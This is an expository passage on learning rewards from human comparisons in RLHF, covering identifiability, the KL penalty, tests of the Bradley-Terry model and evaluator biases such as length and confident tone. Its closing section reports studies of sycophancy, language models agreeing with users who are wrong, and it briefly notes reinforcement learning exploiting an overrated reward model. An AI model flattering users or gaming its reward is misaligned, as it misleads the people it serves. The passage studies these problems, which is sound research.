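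If the task never ends and γ is below 1, adding a constant c to the reward at each step doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. This is potential shaping with the same potential in every state. The argument fails if the task can end, because the potential must be zero in terminal states.

Researchers often avoid the issue by making every episode the same length. *imitation* (2022), which describes an open-source library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, warns that episodes of varying length have confounded earlier evaluations. The library's online documentation explains that the rule for ending an episode leaks information about the task. It recommends fixed-length episodes and cites Christiano and colleagues as an example. Because their episodes never ended early, their agents had to learn from human feedback that something had gone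 wrong. Reward models for text usually avoid the problem because they give one score to the whole reply.

### Scale and the penalty for leaving the reference policy

If β is unknown, the comparisons determine the intended return only up to a positive factor. This factor doesn't affect which policy maximises return, but it does affect the best policy in language-model training, where the objective is usually the reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy (the starting model). The best policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/λ). *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference distribution by the reward.

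Suppose the reference policy writes a good reply, with a reward of 1, and a bad reply, with a reward of 0, equally often. At λ = 1, the best policy writes the good reply 73% of the time. If the learned rewards are twice as large, it does so 88% of the time. The scale of the rewards can also reverse the ranking of two policies. A policy that always writes the good reply has a reward of 1 and a divergence of 0.69, for a net score of 0.31. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it ranks higher. After doubling, the scores are 1.31 and 1, and the reference policy ranks lower.

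The Boltzmann rule gives the same 73%. When the reference policy gives both replies equal probability and β and λ are both 1, the trained policy produces the bad reply exactly as often as evaluators choose it by mistake.

Skalse and colleagues find the same dependence on scale in a related setting, reinforcement learning with a bonus for unpredictable actions. The bonus works like a penalty for moving away from a random policy. Rescaling the reward changes the resulting policy, but potential shaping does not.

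A developer who doesn't know β can still correct a uniform error in scale by adjusting the penalty λ until the model behaves well, because training on βR with penalty λ gives the same policy as training on R with penalty λ/β. No single λ can correct the error if β differs between topics. Suppose evaluators are twice as reliable on arithmetic as on poetry. The learned reward gap between two arithmetic answers will then be twice the gap between two poems that differ by the same amount in R, and the model will move further from its reference policy on arithmetic.

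### Why errorless choices reveal less

RLHF infers how much two options differ in return from how often evaluators choose the one with the lower return. If evaluators never made this mistake, their choices would reveal only the order of the returns.

Suppose the returns of X, Y and Z are 2, 0.5 and 0 in one case and 2, 1.5 and 0 in another. An errorless evaluator picks X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z in both cases, so no number of comparisons among the three could distinguish the cases. Suppose also that the robot can wipe slowly, which always produces Y, or quickly, which produces X or Z with equal probability. The quick method has an expected return of 1, so it is better than the slow method if Y is worth 0.5 and worse if Y is worth 1.5. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational evaluator would pick Y over Z 62% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, so a few dozen comparisons could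 be enough to distinguish the cases.

Knowing how the reward ranks trajectories is enough when actions have deterministic outcomes and the policy only has to find the best trajectory. Skalse and colleagues find that the ranking may not be enough in stochastic environments. It is also not enough for a language model trained with the penalty above, because the size of the difference in reward between two replies determines how often the model writes each.

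An evaluator's errors reveal the size of the reward gap between two options only if they become rarer as the gap grows. If an evaluator picked the worse option 10% of the time whatever the gap, the log-odds of picking the better one would be 2.2 for every pair, and the choices would reveal only which option is better.

If evaluators always pick X over Y and Y over Z, a flexible reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can keep lowering that loss by widening the gaps between the options' rewards, so no finite gap is the best fit. The size of the gaps then depends on when training stops and how strongly it penalizes large rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes an alternative for noiseless preferences that finds the reward by solving a linear program. This drops the assumption about noise, but it can't recover gap sizes that the preferences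 don't determine.

If the options are varied enough, the choices of an evaluator who never errs can show how much more one outcome is worth than another. If the evaluator judges two extra wiped patches to be exactly as good as one more cup left standing, a cup is worth two patches. Even without an exact tie, preferences on either side of a tie narrow the range of what a cup could be worth. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a single tie of this kind determines every reward up to scale. The variety of options may partly explain why Christiano and colleagues' policies did well with labels from an errorless oracle, which judged hundreds of different clips.

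We could also ask the errorless evaluator to choose between Y for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability q and Z otherwise. The evaluator would be indifferent at q = 0.25 if Y is worth 0.5, and at q = 0.75 if Y is worth 1.5, so these choices would reveal Y's value. Economists' standard method of measuring utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, relies on such choices, which also account for the last row of the table. In RLHF, evaluators only compare one clip with another, so the same information has to come from their mistakes.

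### The eight conditions

The proof, together with the fitting step that puts it into practice, depends on the following conditions.

1. A reward function exists, so that everything an evaluator cares about in a trajectory comes down to one number, its return.
2. All evaluators share this reward function.
3. They choose Boltzmann-rationally, with the same β for every pair.
4. They are competent to judge how good the behaviour is.
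5. They see everything that affects the return.
6. The comparisons cover all the behaviour that the policy might produce, and chains of comparisons connect it.
7. The number of comparisons is unlimited.
8. The reward model can represent the intended returns, and training finds the best fit.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* calls the first condition, reliance on a single reward, a strong assumption. Under a single reward, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so they must sum to zero around any loop. That is impossible if evaluators mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since all three log-odds are then positive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. For example, an evaluator might choose between A and B on tidiness, between B and C on speed, and between C and A on noise.

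Condition 2 is more plausible when evaluators work from the same instructions. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with a fixed reward, and justify this by pointing to cases where a written policy or constitution guides people's choices. The proof then recovers the reward implied by those instructions, as the evaluators understood them.

The proof depends less on the Boltzmann rule than on a correct model of the noise. Suppose the probability of choosing A over B is F(R(A) − R(B)) for some strictly increasing function F. A learner that knows F can invert it to recover the return difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, uses this general form and treats the Bradley-Terry model as one choice of F. If evaluators had Thurstone's normal noise and the learner knew it, the rest of the proof would still hold. But a learner that inverts the wrong function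 can get the return differences wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of error, so it is important to know how much a small error in the model can change the learned reward.

Competence and observation can fail separately. An evaluator may see everything the robot does without knowing that its cleaning fluid ruins varnish. Another may know this but watch through a camera that doesn't show the damage, so their choice depends on what they believe happened.

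### Coverage, finite data and fit

Step 3 of the proof compares every trajectory with one reference. Evaluators can also connect two trajectories through a chain of comparisons, because return differences add. But if they compare A only with B and C only with D, the data leave two constants undetermined, one for each pair. Returns of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D would be indistinguishable from 3, 2, 101 and 100, and a policy trained on the second set would produce C instead of A.

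*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the standard condition that, for a fixed set of items and a finite number of comparisons, the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Otherwise, the fit can push some group of items infinitely far above the rest. A reward model for text can make up for missing links by scoring features that different replies share, but comparisons between poems still provide little information about how good a poem is relative to a piece of code.

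The proof also needs an exact probability for each pair, which is hard to estimate when errors are rare. The standard error of a log-odds estimated from n comparisons is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. For a return gap of 1 at β = 1, this is 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. For a gap of 10, 10,000 comparisons would probably include no errors, so they would show which option is better but give no finite estimate of the gap. Splitting the 10,000 comparisons evenly across a chain of ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, would measure the whole gap with a standard error of 0.23.

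Pukdee and colleagues bound the error in the learned gaps for more general reward models. Their bound shrinks with more data and grows as "connectivity" falls. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs reveal the differences between reward functions that matter on the test data. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

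They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose instructions from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels 82% of the time. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus more on safety and had much lower connectivity to the test set, and the models trained on them reached 74% and 75%. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78%. These results fit the theory only roughly, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and did no worse. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the experiment measures how well learning transfers between datasets, not how well it recovers human preferences.

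Another of their simulations shows that a large amount of data can still fall far short of unlimited data. It had only 16 items, choices that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a neural network with the same architecture as the one that generated the true scores. After 128 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points. After 131,072, they were still off by 2.8 points, hardly better than with a quarter of the data. The network could represent the true scores, so the remaining error probably came from training.

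A small average error also doesn't guarantee a good policy. If the learned return of every trajectory a policy could produce were within ε of the intended return, after allowing for the constant and the scale, the policy with the highest learned return would fall short of the best possible intended return by at most 2ε. But the average error over the comparisons can be small even when a few trajectories have large errors, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards any that the reward model overrates, as it did with the Pong agent trained only on early comparisons.

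### The sense of outer alignment

When all eight conditions hold, the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the intended reward, in the environment the comparisons covered. The proof establishes outer alignment in this sense. The two functions may still assign different rewards to every individual step. Agreement on the whole ranking is stronger than agreement on the best policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the ranking may be prudent, because reinforcement learning may not find the best policy in practice.

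The proof shows that training recovers the evaluators' reward, but outer alignment in Hubinger and colleagues' sense concerns the programmers' goal. If the programmers' instructions failed to convey what they wanted, training will recover a reward that differs from that goal. In language models, the learned reward is also only part of the training objective. Even with a perfect reward model and λ = 1, the best policy in the earlier example writes the bad reply 27% of the time, because the penalty favours staying close to the reference policy. Inner alignment remains a separate problem.

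A perfect fit to the Bradley-Terry model does not show that the scores reflect anyone's intended reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that preference data fit the model exactly whenever the preferred and rejected replies to each prompt come from two independent sources. The learned score is then the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the first source and its probability under the second. Suppose a developer labels every reply from a strong model "preferred" and every reply from a weak one "rejected", and the strong model cites a source in 60% of its replies and the weak one in 20%. A reward model based only on whether a reply contains a citation would fit these labels perfectly and assign a citation 1.79 units of return, even though nobody had compared any two replies.

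## Testing whether evaluators' choices fit the Boltzmann model

The recovery proof assumes that evaluators have a reward function and that they choose by the Boltzmann rule, with the same β for every pair. Nobody can observe the reward function, but the assumption restricts which choice frequencies can occur together, so comparison data can contradict it. The largest body of human data tested so far shows small but regular departures from the rule. Most RLHF datasets have too few labels per pair to provide much evidence for or against it.

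### Five checks

| Check | Data it needs | Result that counts against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | The same person judges the same pair twice, some time apart | People repeat their choice no more often on pairs with a large gap than on close ones |
| Lapse rate | Pairs with an obvious winner | Errors level off instead of vanishing as the gap grows |
| Additivity of log-odds | At least three options, with many labels on every pair | Choice rates of 73% and 73% along a chain, but not 88% from end to end |
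| Transitivity | The same as for additivity | Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence from other options | Choices from sets that share two options | A third option changes the odds between the other two |

Additivity is stricter than transitivity. If evaluators chose the first clip over the last 75% of the time, they would rank the clips consistently but still fail the additivity check. A single reward can explain the choices only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that this condition is also sufficient when the comparisons connect all the options.

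Evaluators can pass this check and still lead the learner to the wrong reward. Suppose they value good lighting in a clip as much as one wiped patch. Their log-odds still add up, but the learned reward includes a bonus for lighting. Consistency tests can't detect this kind of error, in which evaluators favour a particular feature.

### How many labels a test takes

Estimating a choice probability of 73% to within 5 points, at 95% confidence, takes about 300 independent labels on the same pair. Most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, and even the five annotators per pair that Reflection used to calibrate its AI judges are far too few. With 300 labels on each of the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C, the additivity check would still miss moderate failures, because any rate between about 82% and 92% for A over C would be consistent with the predicted 88%.

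If a dataset has only two responses to each prompt, additivity and transitivity can't fail, because there are no loops of comparisons. The Boltzmann model can fit any choice probability by adjusting the gap in reward between the two responses.

Testers can get around the shortage by pooling many pairs. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, devised a test for n items with k comparisons per pair. The smallest overall deviation it can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so a few comparisons per pair are enough if many items are compared with one another. When they applied the test to sport, results between eight cricket teams from 1999 to 2017 mostly failed it, partly because home teams had an advantage that a single strength per team can't represent. American football results fitted well over a few seasons but worse over many,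 probably because teams' strengths changed. Evaluators can change too, as Reflection's annotators did while Beam improved.

The tester also needs the raw labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. This may improve the training data, but it removes evidence against the Bradley-Terry model.

### Repeat answers, agreement and lapses

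If an evaluator sees the same pair of clips twice, picks the better clip with probability p each time, and doesn't remember the first answer, the two answers will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 61% at p = 0.73 and 79% at p = 0.88.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two AI responses to a query on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, which is the rate expected if each judgement favours the participant's usual choice with a probability p of about 0.8. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The Boltzmann rule predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few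 comparisons the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 22 points. Some participants may also have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

Developers more often report agreement between different people. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported about 73% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data. Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers who compared responses for an early assistant. If everyone shared one reward and one β, and all pairs were equally hard, these rates would imply that each person chose the higher-reward response with probability p of about 0.84 and 0.76, respectively. But 73% agreement could equally come from people who never err but want different things. To separate noise from disagreement, developers would need repeat answers from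 the same annotators on the same pairs, which these agreement rates don't include.

Lapses are easier to measure, because nearly every error on an obvious pair is a lapse and testers can pool errors across pairs. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, estimated a lapse rate of 12% from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four AI answers on one screen. This is close to the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, but it comes from fitting a model to all the choices, so it may include other departures from that model.

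### Cycles in human choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that some people's choices can run in predictable cycles. One of his experiments used five gambles. From the first to the last, the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chance as a slice of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, and people tended to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chance was plain between the first gamble and the last, and many of the same people chose the last, which was more likely to win. Each participant judged every pair 20 times. The experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are, because Tversky had selected the eight participants from eighteen students for showing some tendency to choose this way.

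An evaluator could judge the table robot in the same way. Suppose one clip shows five patches wiped in 30 seconds, another shows four in 25 seconds, and another shows three in 20 seconds. If the evaluator ignores a difference of one patch and chooses the shorter clip, they prefer four patches to five and three to four. But they prefer five to three, because a difference of two patches is too large to ignore.

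Psychologists have disputed Tversky's analysis for decades. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to his statistics, which did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. *Risky decision making* adds that people may switch between several transitive orders and also make errors. Suppose an evaluator ranks three clips A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, each a third of the time. Each ranking is transitive, but the evaluator chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of those three preferences, so no mixture of rankings can make the three rates add up to more than 200%. Three rates of 80% would exceed that limit and be evidence of real cycles.

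Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences was lacking. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, later made a stronger case for intransitive cycles. They drew on the fact that three lotteries can beat one another in a cycle. If one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7, then the first pays more than the second in five cases out of nine, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Using lotteries of this kind, they found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choices, even after considering explanations that combine transitive preferences with random choice.

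Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right that people switch between orders and their preferences are transitive at each moment, RLHF has a problem, because the recovery proof needs one reward throughout. The evaluator with three moods never holds an intransitive preference, but the log-odds around the loop are 0.69 each and sum to 2.08. The Boltzmann model requires them to sum to zero, so no single reward can fit those choices. The same pattern can arise when several people with consistent preferences disagree.

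### What a cycle rate means

Recent work on language-model data reports cycle rates mainly for AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that judgments of long-form answers violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a rate of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model on two public preference datasets.

These rates need a baseline. If coin flips decide each pairwise choice among three options, the choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. A perfectly Boltzmann-rational evaluator who judges each pair once, with β = 1 and returns of 2, 1 and 0, produces a cycle 13% of the time, so a cycle rate of 10% among single human votes would be no evidence against the Boltzmann model. But if a judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, every cycle is a real inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language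 model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles in a language model's choices can also come from a mixture of consistent orderings.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models' choices between films, uses good baselines. It compares the observed share of cycles with the shares produced by coin flips and by choices simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. It also checks how well the fitted scores predict pairs left out of the fit.

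The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under the Boltzmann rule, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is exactly as likely as its reverse, because the log-odds around the loop sum to zero. Makur and Singh use this symmetry to set their test's threshold, by reversing cycles in the data at random. A habit like that of Tversky's students breaks the symmetry by producing more cycles in one direction.

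### Duplicates and near-copies

Luce's Choice Axiom also fails in a well-known thought experiment. Gérard Debreu proposed it in 1960 using two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers retold it with buses. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The city adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a third of the trips. A real commuter would more plausibly keep driving half the time and split the remaining trips between the buses.

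Most RLHF comparisons involve only two options, so a duplicate can't draw choices away from the option it copies, but similarity can still cause violations of the Boltzmann rule. Deriving the rule from noisy utility requires each option's random error to be independent. If two clips are nearly identical, whatever makes the evaluator momentarily overrate one will also make them overrate the other, and the errors mostly cancel. The evaluator then picks the better clip more reliably than the rule predicts from the difference in returns, as if β were higher for that pair.

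Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect in 1.8 million votes on 129 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. If each model has one score, those scores determine the log-odds of every match. Relative to unrelated pairs, the actual log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied for two versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 times for models of different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same laboratory. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

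They also tested additivity without fitting any scores. For each pair of models, they compared the direct log-odds with those implied by results against shared opponents. Additivity requires a slope of 1 between the two. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models and 1.28 for versions of the same model. So additivity worked well on average for unrelated models, although an average slope doesn't show that it held for each pair. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a similar pattern.

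Xing also found more cyclic structure in Arena votes than sampling noise explains, but proposes a different cause. Xing suggests that people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, and that when a difference is hard to notice, the vote stays near 50–50 however much the difference matters. Bakshi and colleagues object that this predicts less decisive votes between models that are hard to tell apart, whereas votes between near-copies are more decisive. Related models do tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions compared with 35% between unrelated models. The extra decisiveness appears in the votes that are not ties, and for versions it falls from 1.37 to 1.21 when the analysis includes all ties.

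To test the bus example directly, Bakshi and colleagues showed four AI judges sets of two or three answers and collected 138,400 judgements. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the other two raised the log-odds of the uncopied answer against the copied one by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), compared with 0.69 in the bus example. Within individual prompts the shift was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero. The human choices in PRISM showed a clear shift for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

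It is unclear how far this applies to reward models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers the Bradley-Terry model a natural fit for ranking chatbots, which play many matches like sports teams, but less straightforward for scoring individual responses. An Arena score is an average over prompts, so additivity could fail because models are strong on different questions. Bakshi and colleagues therefore also analysed 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Two samples from the same policy are the nearest thing to copies in RLHF, and the log-odds between them were 1.17 times the expected size. But the factor was only 1.02 in the training portion of the data, and choices were less decisive when the two summaries were more alike. They call the result inconclusive.

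### Whether there is a reward function to find

All these tests assume that evaluators already have a reward function and apply it imperfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues instead that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, that preferences don't fully capture those values, and that some values may be impossible to measure on one scale. For example, an evaluator may never have considered how many clean patches are worth the risk to a grandmother's cup. On this view, the comparison prompts the evaluator to work out an answer, and a different comparison might have led to a different answer.

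Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, makes a similar case against applying the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which derives a single utility function from a few axioms. He argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be intransitive when the options are complex. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call for human models that vary by person, situation and time, since evaluators learn and tire as they work. Both papers argue about what a realistic model needs, and neither presents new measurements of evaluators.

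Existing consistency data can't settle the dispute, because we would expect repeat agreement of 68% both from noise around a fixed reward and from people who form a new preference each time. A better test would change the wording of the question or the order of the comparisons, since either change may shift a constructed preference predictably but should not affect random noise. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* tries four wordings on language models, with 4,000 comparisons for each. Even if people showed a clear framing effect, a defender of the Boltzmann model could call it a bias on top of a fixed reward.

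The two sides disagree about whether one way of asking deserves priority. Xing defines the target as a "deliberative reward", the evaluation a person would make after processing all the relevant information by the intended criterion. This reward needn't exist in anyone's head beforehand, but it must be stable. If careful reflection could lead to different evaluations depending on where it began, there would be several deliberative rewards and no fact about which one the comparisons should recover.

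Many practitioners defend the model more modestly, arguing that a score can be useful without being anyone's true reward. *Skywork-Reward-V2* accepts that human preferences are often intransitive and uses the Bradley-Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for them. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) notes that the fitted scores have well-understood statistical errors even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, so with enough votes they converge to the best available approximation. The Arena data support this defence for ranking language models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for related language models, the largest change in any rating was 8 Elo points, and the loss on new votes fell by only about 0.1%, mostly from better predictions of ties.

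The score has to meet more requirements in RLHF than on a leaderboard. Language-model training depends on the sizes of reward gaps as well as their order, and it produces responses unlike those that evaluators compared. A score that closely approximates past choices may therefore work poorly in training. If no intended reward exists, accuracy on new comparisons can't show that training has recovered it. The developer then has to judge the score by whether people, on reflection, endorse the behaviour it produces.

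## Systematic biases in human comparisons

Evaluators' choices can be fully consistent and still favour qualities that the evaluators would not, on reflection, want rewarded. An evaluator may prefer the longer of two equally good answers, or believe a false claim because it sounds confident. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but each of these biases keeps favouring the same quality, so the reward model learns it as if it were one of the evaluators' values.

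### Why more data removes noise but not bias

Suppose evaluators respond to some feature f, such as a confident tone, as if it were worth b units of return. Their choices then follow the Boltzmann rule with a bonus added to each return:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) + b·f(A) − R(B) − b·f(B)]))

The recovery proof works exactly as before. The log-odds of A against a reference trajectory Z are β[R(A) + b·f(A)] minus a term that is the same for every A, so the learned return is

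R̂(A) = β[R(A) + b·f(A)] + constant

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. Unlimited data would reveal the return plus the bonus, and never the return alone.

For example, suppose a hesitant but correct answer has a return of 1 and a confident but wrong answer has a return of 0. At β = 1, an unbiased evaluator picks the correct answer 73% of the time. If the evaluator adds 1.5 for confidence, the apparent gap changes from 1 to −0.5, and the evaluator picks the correct answer only 38% of the time. With more comparisons, the estimated gap converges on −0.5, not 1. Extra noise does less harm here. If β fell to 0.5 and there were no bias, the evaluator would pick the correct answer 62% of the time, and the learned gap would halve but keep its sign.

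A majority vote of five evaluators reduces errors from noise but increases errors from bias. It would raise accuracy from 73% to 88% for unbiased evaluators and lower it from 38% to 28% for biased ones.

Someone who really valued confidence at 1.5 would make the same choices as the biased evaluator, so a developer can't tell from comparisons alone which of the two they have hired. To call the bonus a bias, we need a standard outside the comparisons, such as a fact-check or the evaluator's own judgement after more thought.

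Errors that look like noise may also be systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets. This changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors scattered evenly around each person's true rating would have left the averages roughly unchanged. However, the inconsistent annotators may have held different views about harm, so bias isn't necessarily the cause of the shift.

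### Length

People tend to prefer longer answers, up to a point. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers' quality ratings rose with length until the answers began to repeat themselves. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, reports a similar pattern in comparisons. Annotators had a weak tendency to choose the longer response when the lengths differed moderately and the shorter one when they differed greatly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found only a modest effect of length in human preference data, and length alone could not separate chosen responses from rejected ones.

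A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preference with a separate standard by scoring AI responses to clinical cases on safety-critical criteria. The winning responses were systematically longer, and responses that won more comparisons tended to score worse. This is evidence that preference and safety diverge, but it doesn't establish that length caused the divergence.

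### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues also ran an experiment on tone. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers, who could check Wikipedia or Google, to mark factual errors. The researchers labelled about 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
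|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles by error rate in the reverse of the researchers' order. They marked errors about half as often in assertive responses as in ordinary ones, although the researchers found slightly more errors in the assertive ones. Cautious responses probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The exact rates are uncertain because the subset was divided among five styles and the researchers who labelled it knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers also missed most of the errors in ordinary responses, so tone explains only some of the errors they missed.

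Missing an error matters less if spotting it would barely change an evaluator's overall preference. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 responses and another group rate the responses' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the first group had noticed them. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but it is unclear from this whether confidence makes a response seem better or better responses sound more confident. The crowdworkers rated individual responses rather than choosing between them, so the size of these effects may differ in RLHF comparisons.

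Students can miss errors in feedback on their own work. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) tested AI feedback on physics problems and found errors in 13 of 64 cases. Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. On average, students rated the incorrect feedback 4.0 for correctness and the correct feedback 4.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only nine of the ratings were for incorrect feedback, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

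### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which response people chose. This regression has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so its coefficients estimate βb from the algebra above.

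Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response with one of these features might beat an otherwise equal response 56% of the time, a difference of 0.24 in log-odds. Truthfulness also raised the chance of being preferred. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters, but a feature outside the list could explain part of the effect.

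Sharma and colleagues then ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access compared two responses to a user who had stated the misconception. One was a persuasive argument that the user was right, and the other was an explanation of why the user was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time on the hardest ones. It scored the agreeing response higher 95% of the time when the alternative was a correction with no explanation, but such a correction also scores lower for being unhelpful.

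The crowdworkers in this test were not the users who held the misconceptions, so nobody was flattering them. Their mistakes seem to come more from failing to notice errors, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, than from a wish to hear agreement. The researchers had also used a reward model to select the agreeing responses from 4,096 attempts, which made these responses more persuasive than typical ones.

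Agreement is often the right response, so a dataset in which most users are right will show a preference for it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to score both the validity of each user's claim and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the researchers' majority judgement on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows results for three datasets of human choices. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less.

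| Dataset | More agreeable response wins, ignoring ties in agreeableness | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 59% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (website users) | 59% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 52% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

These results weaken the claim that people generally prefer flattery. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, people favoured agreement more when the user was right. Sharma and colleagues included truthfulness in their regression, which partly answers this objection. The Arena margin for invalid moral claims is much more worrying, but in all these comparisons the responses may also differ in length, tone and quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly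 because people took on different roles. An Arena visitor picks a favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values.

Even when evaluators agree only with valid claims, agreement and quality may be correlated in the training data. The reward model may then learn a general bonus for agreement and apply it to responses that agree with users who are wrong. Checking the evaluators for errors would not reveal this bias, because it comes from how the model fits the data.

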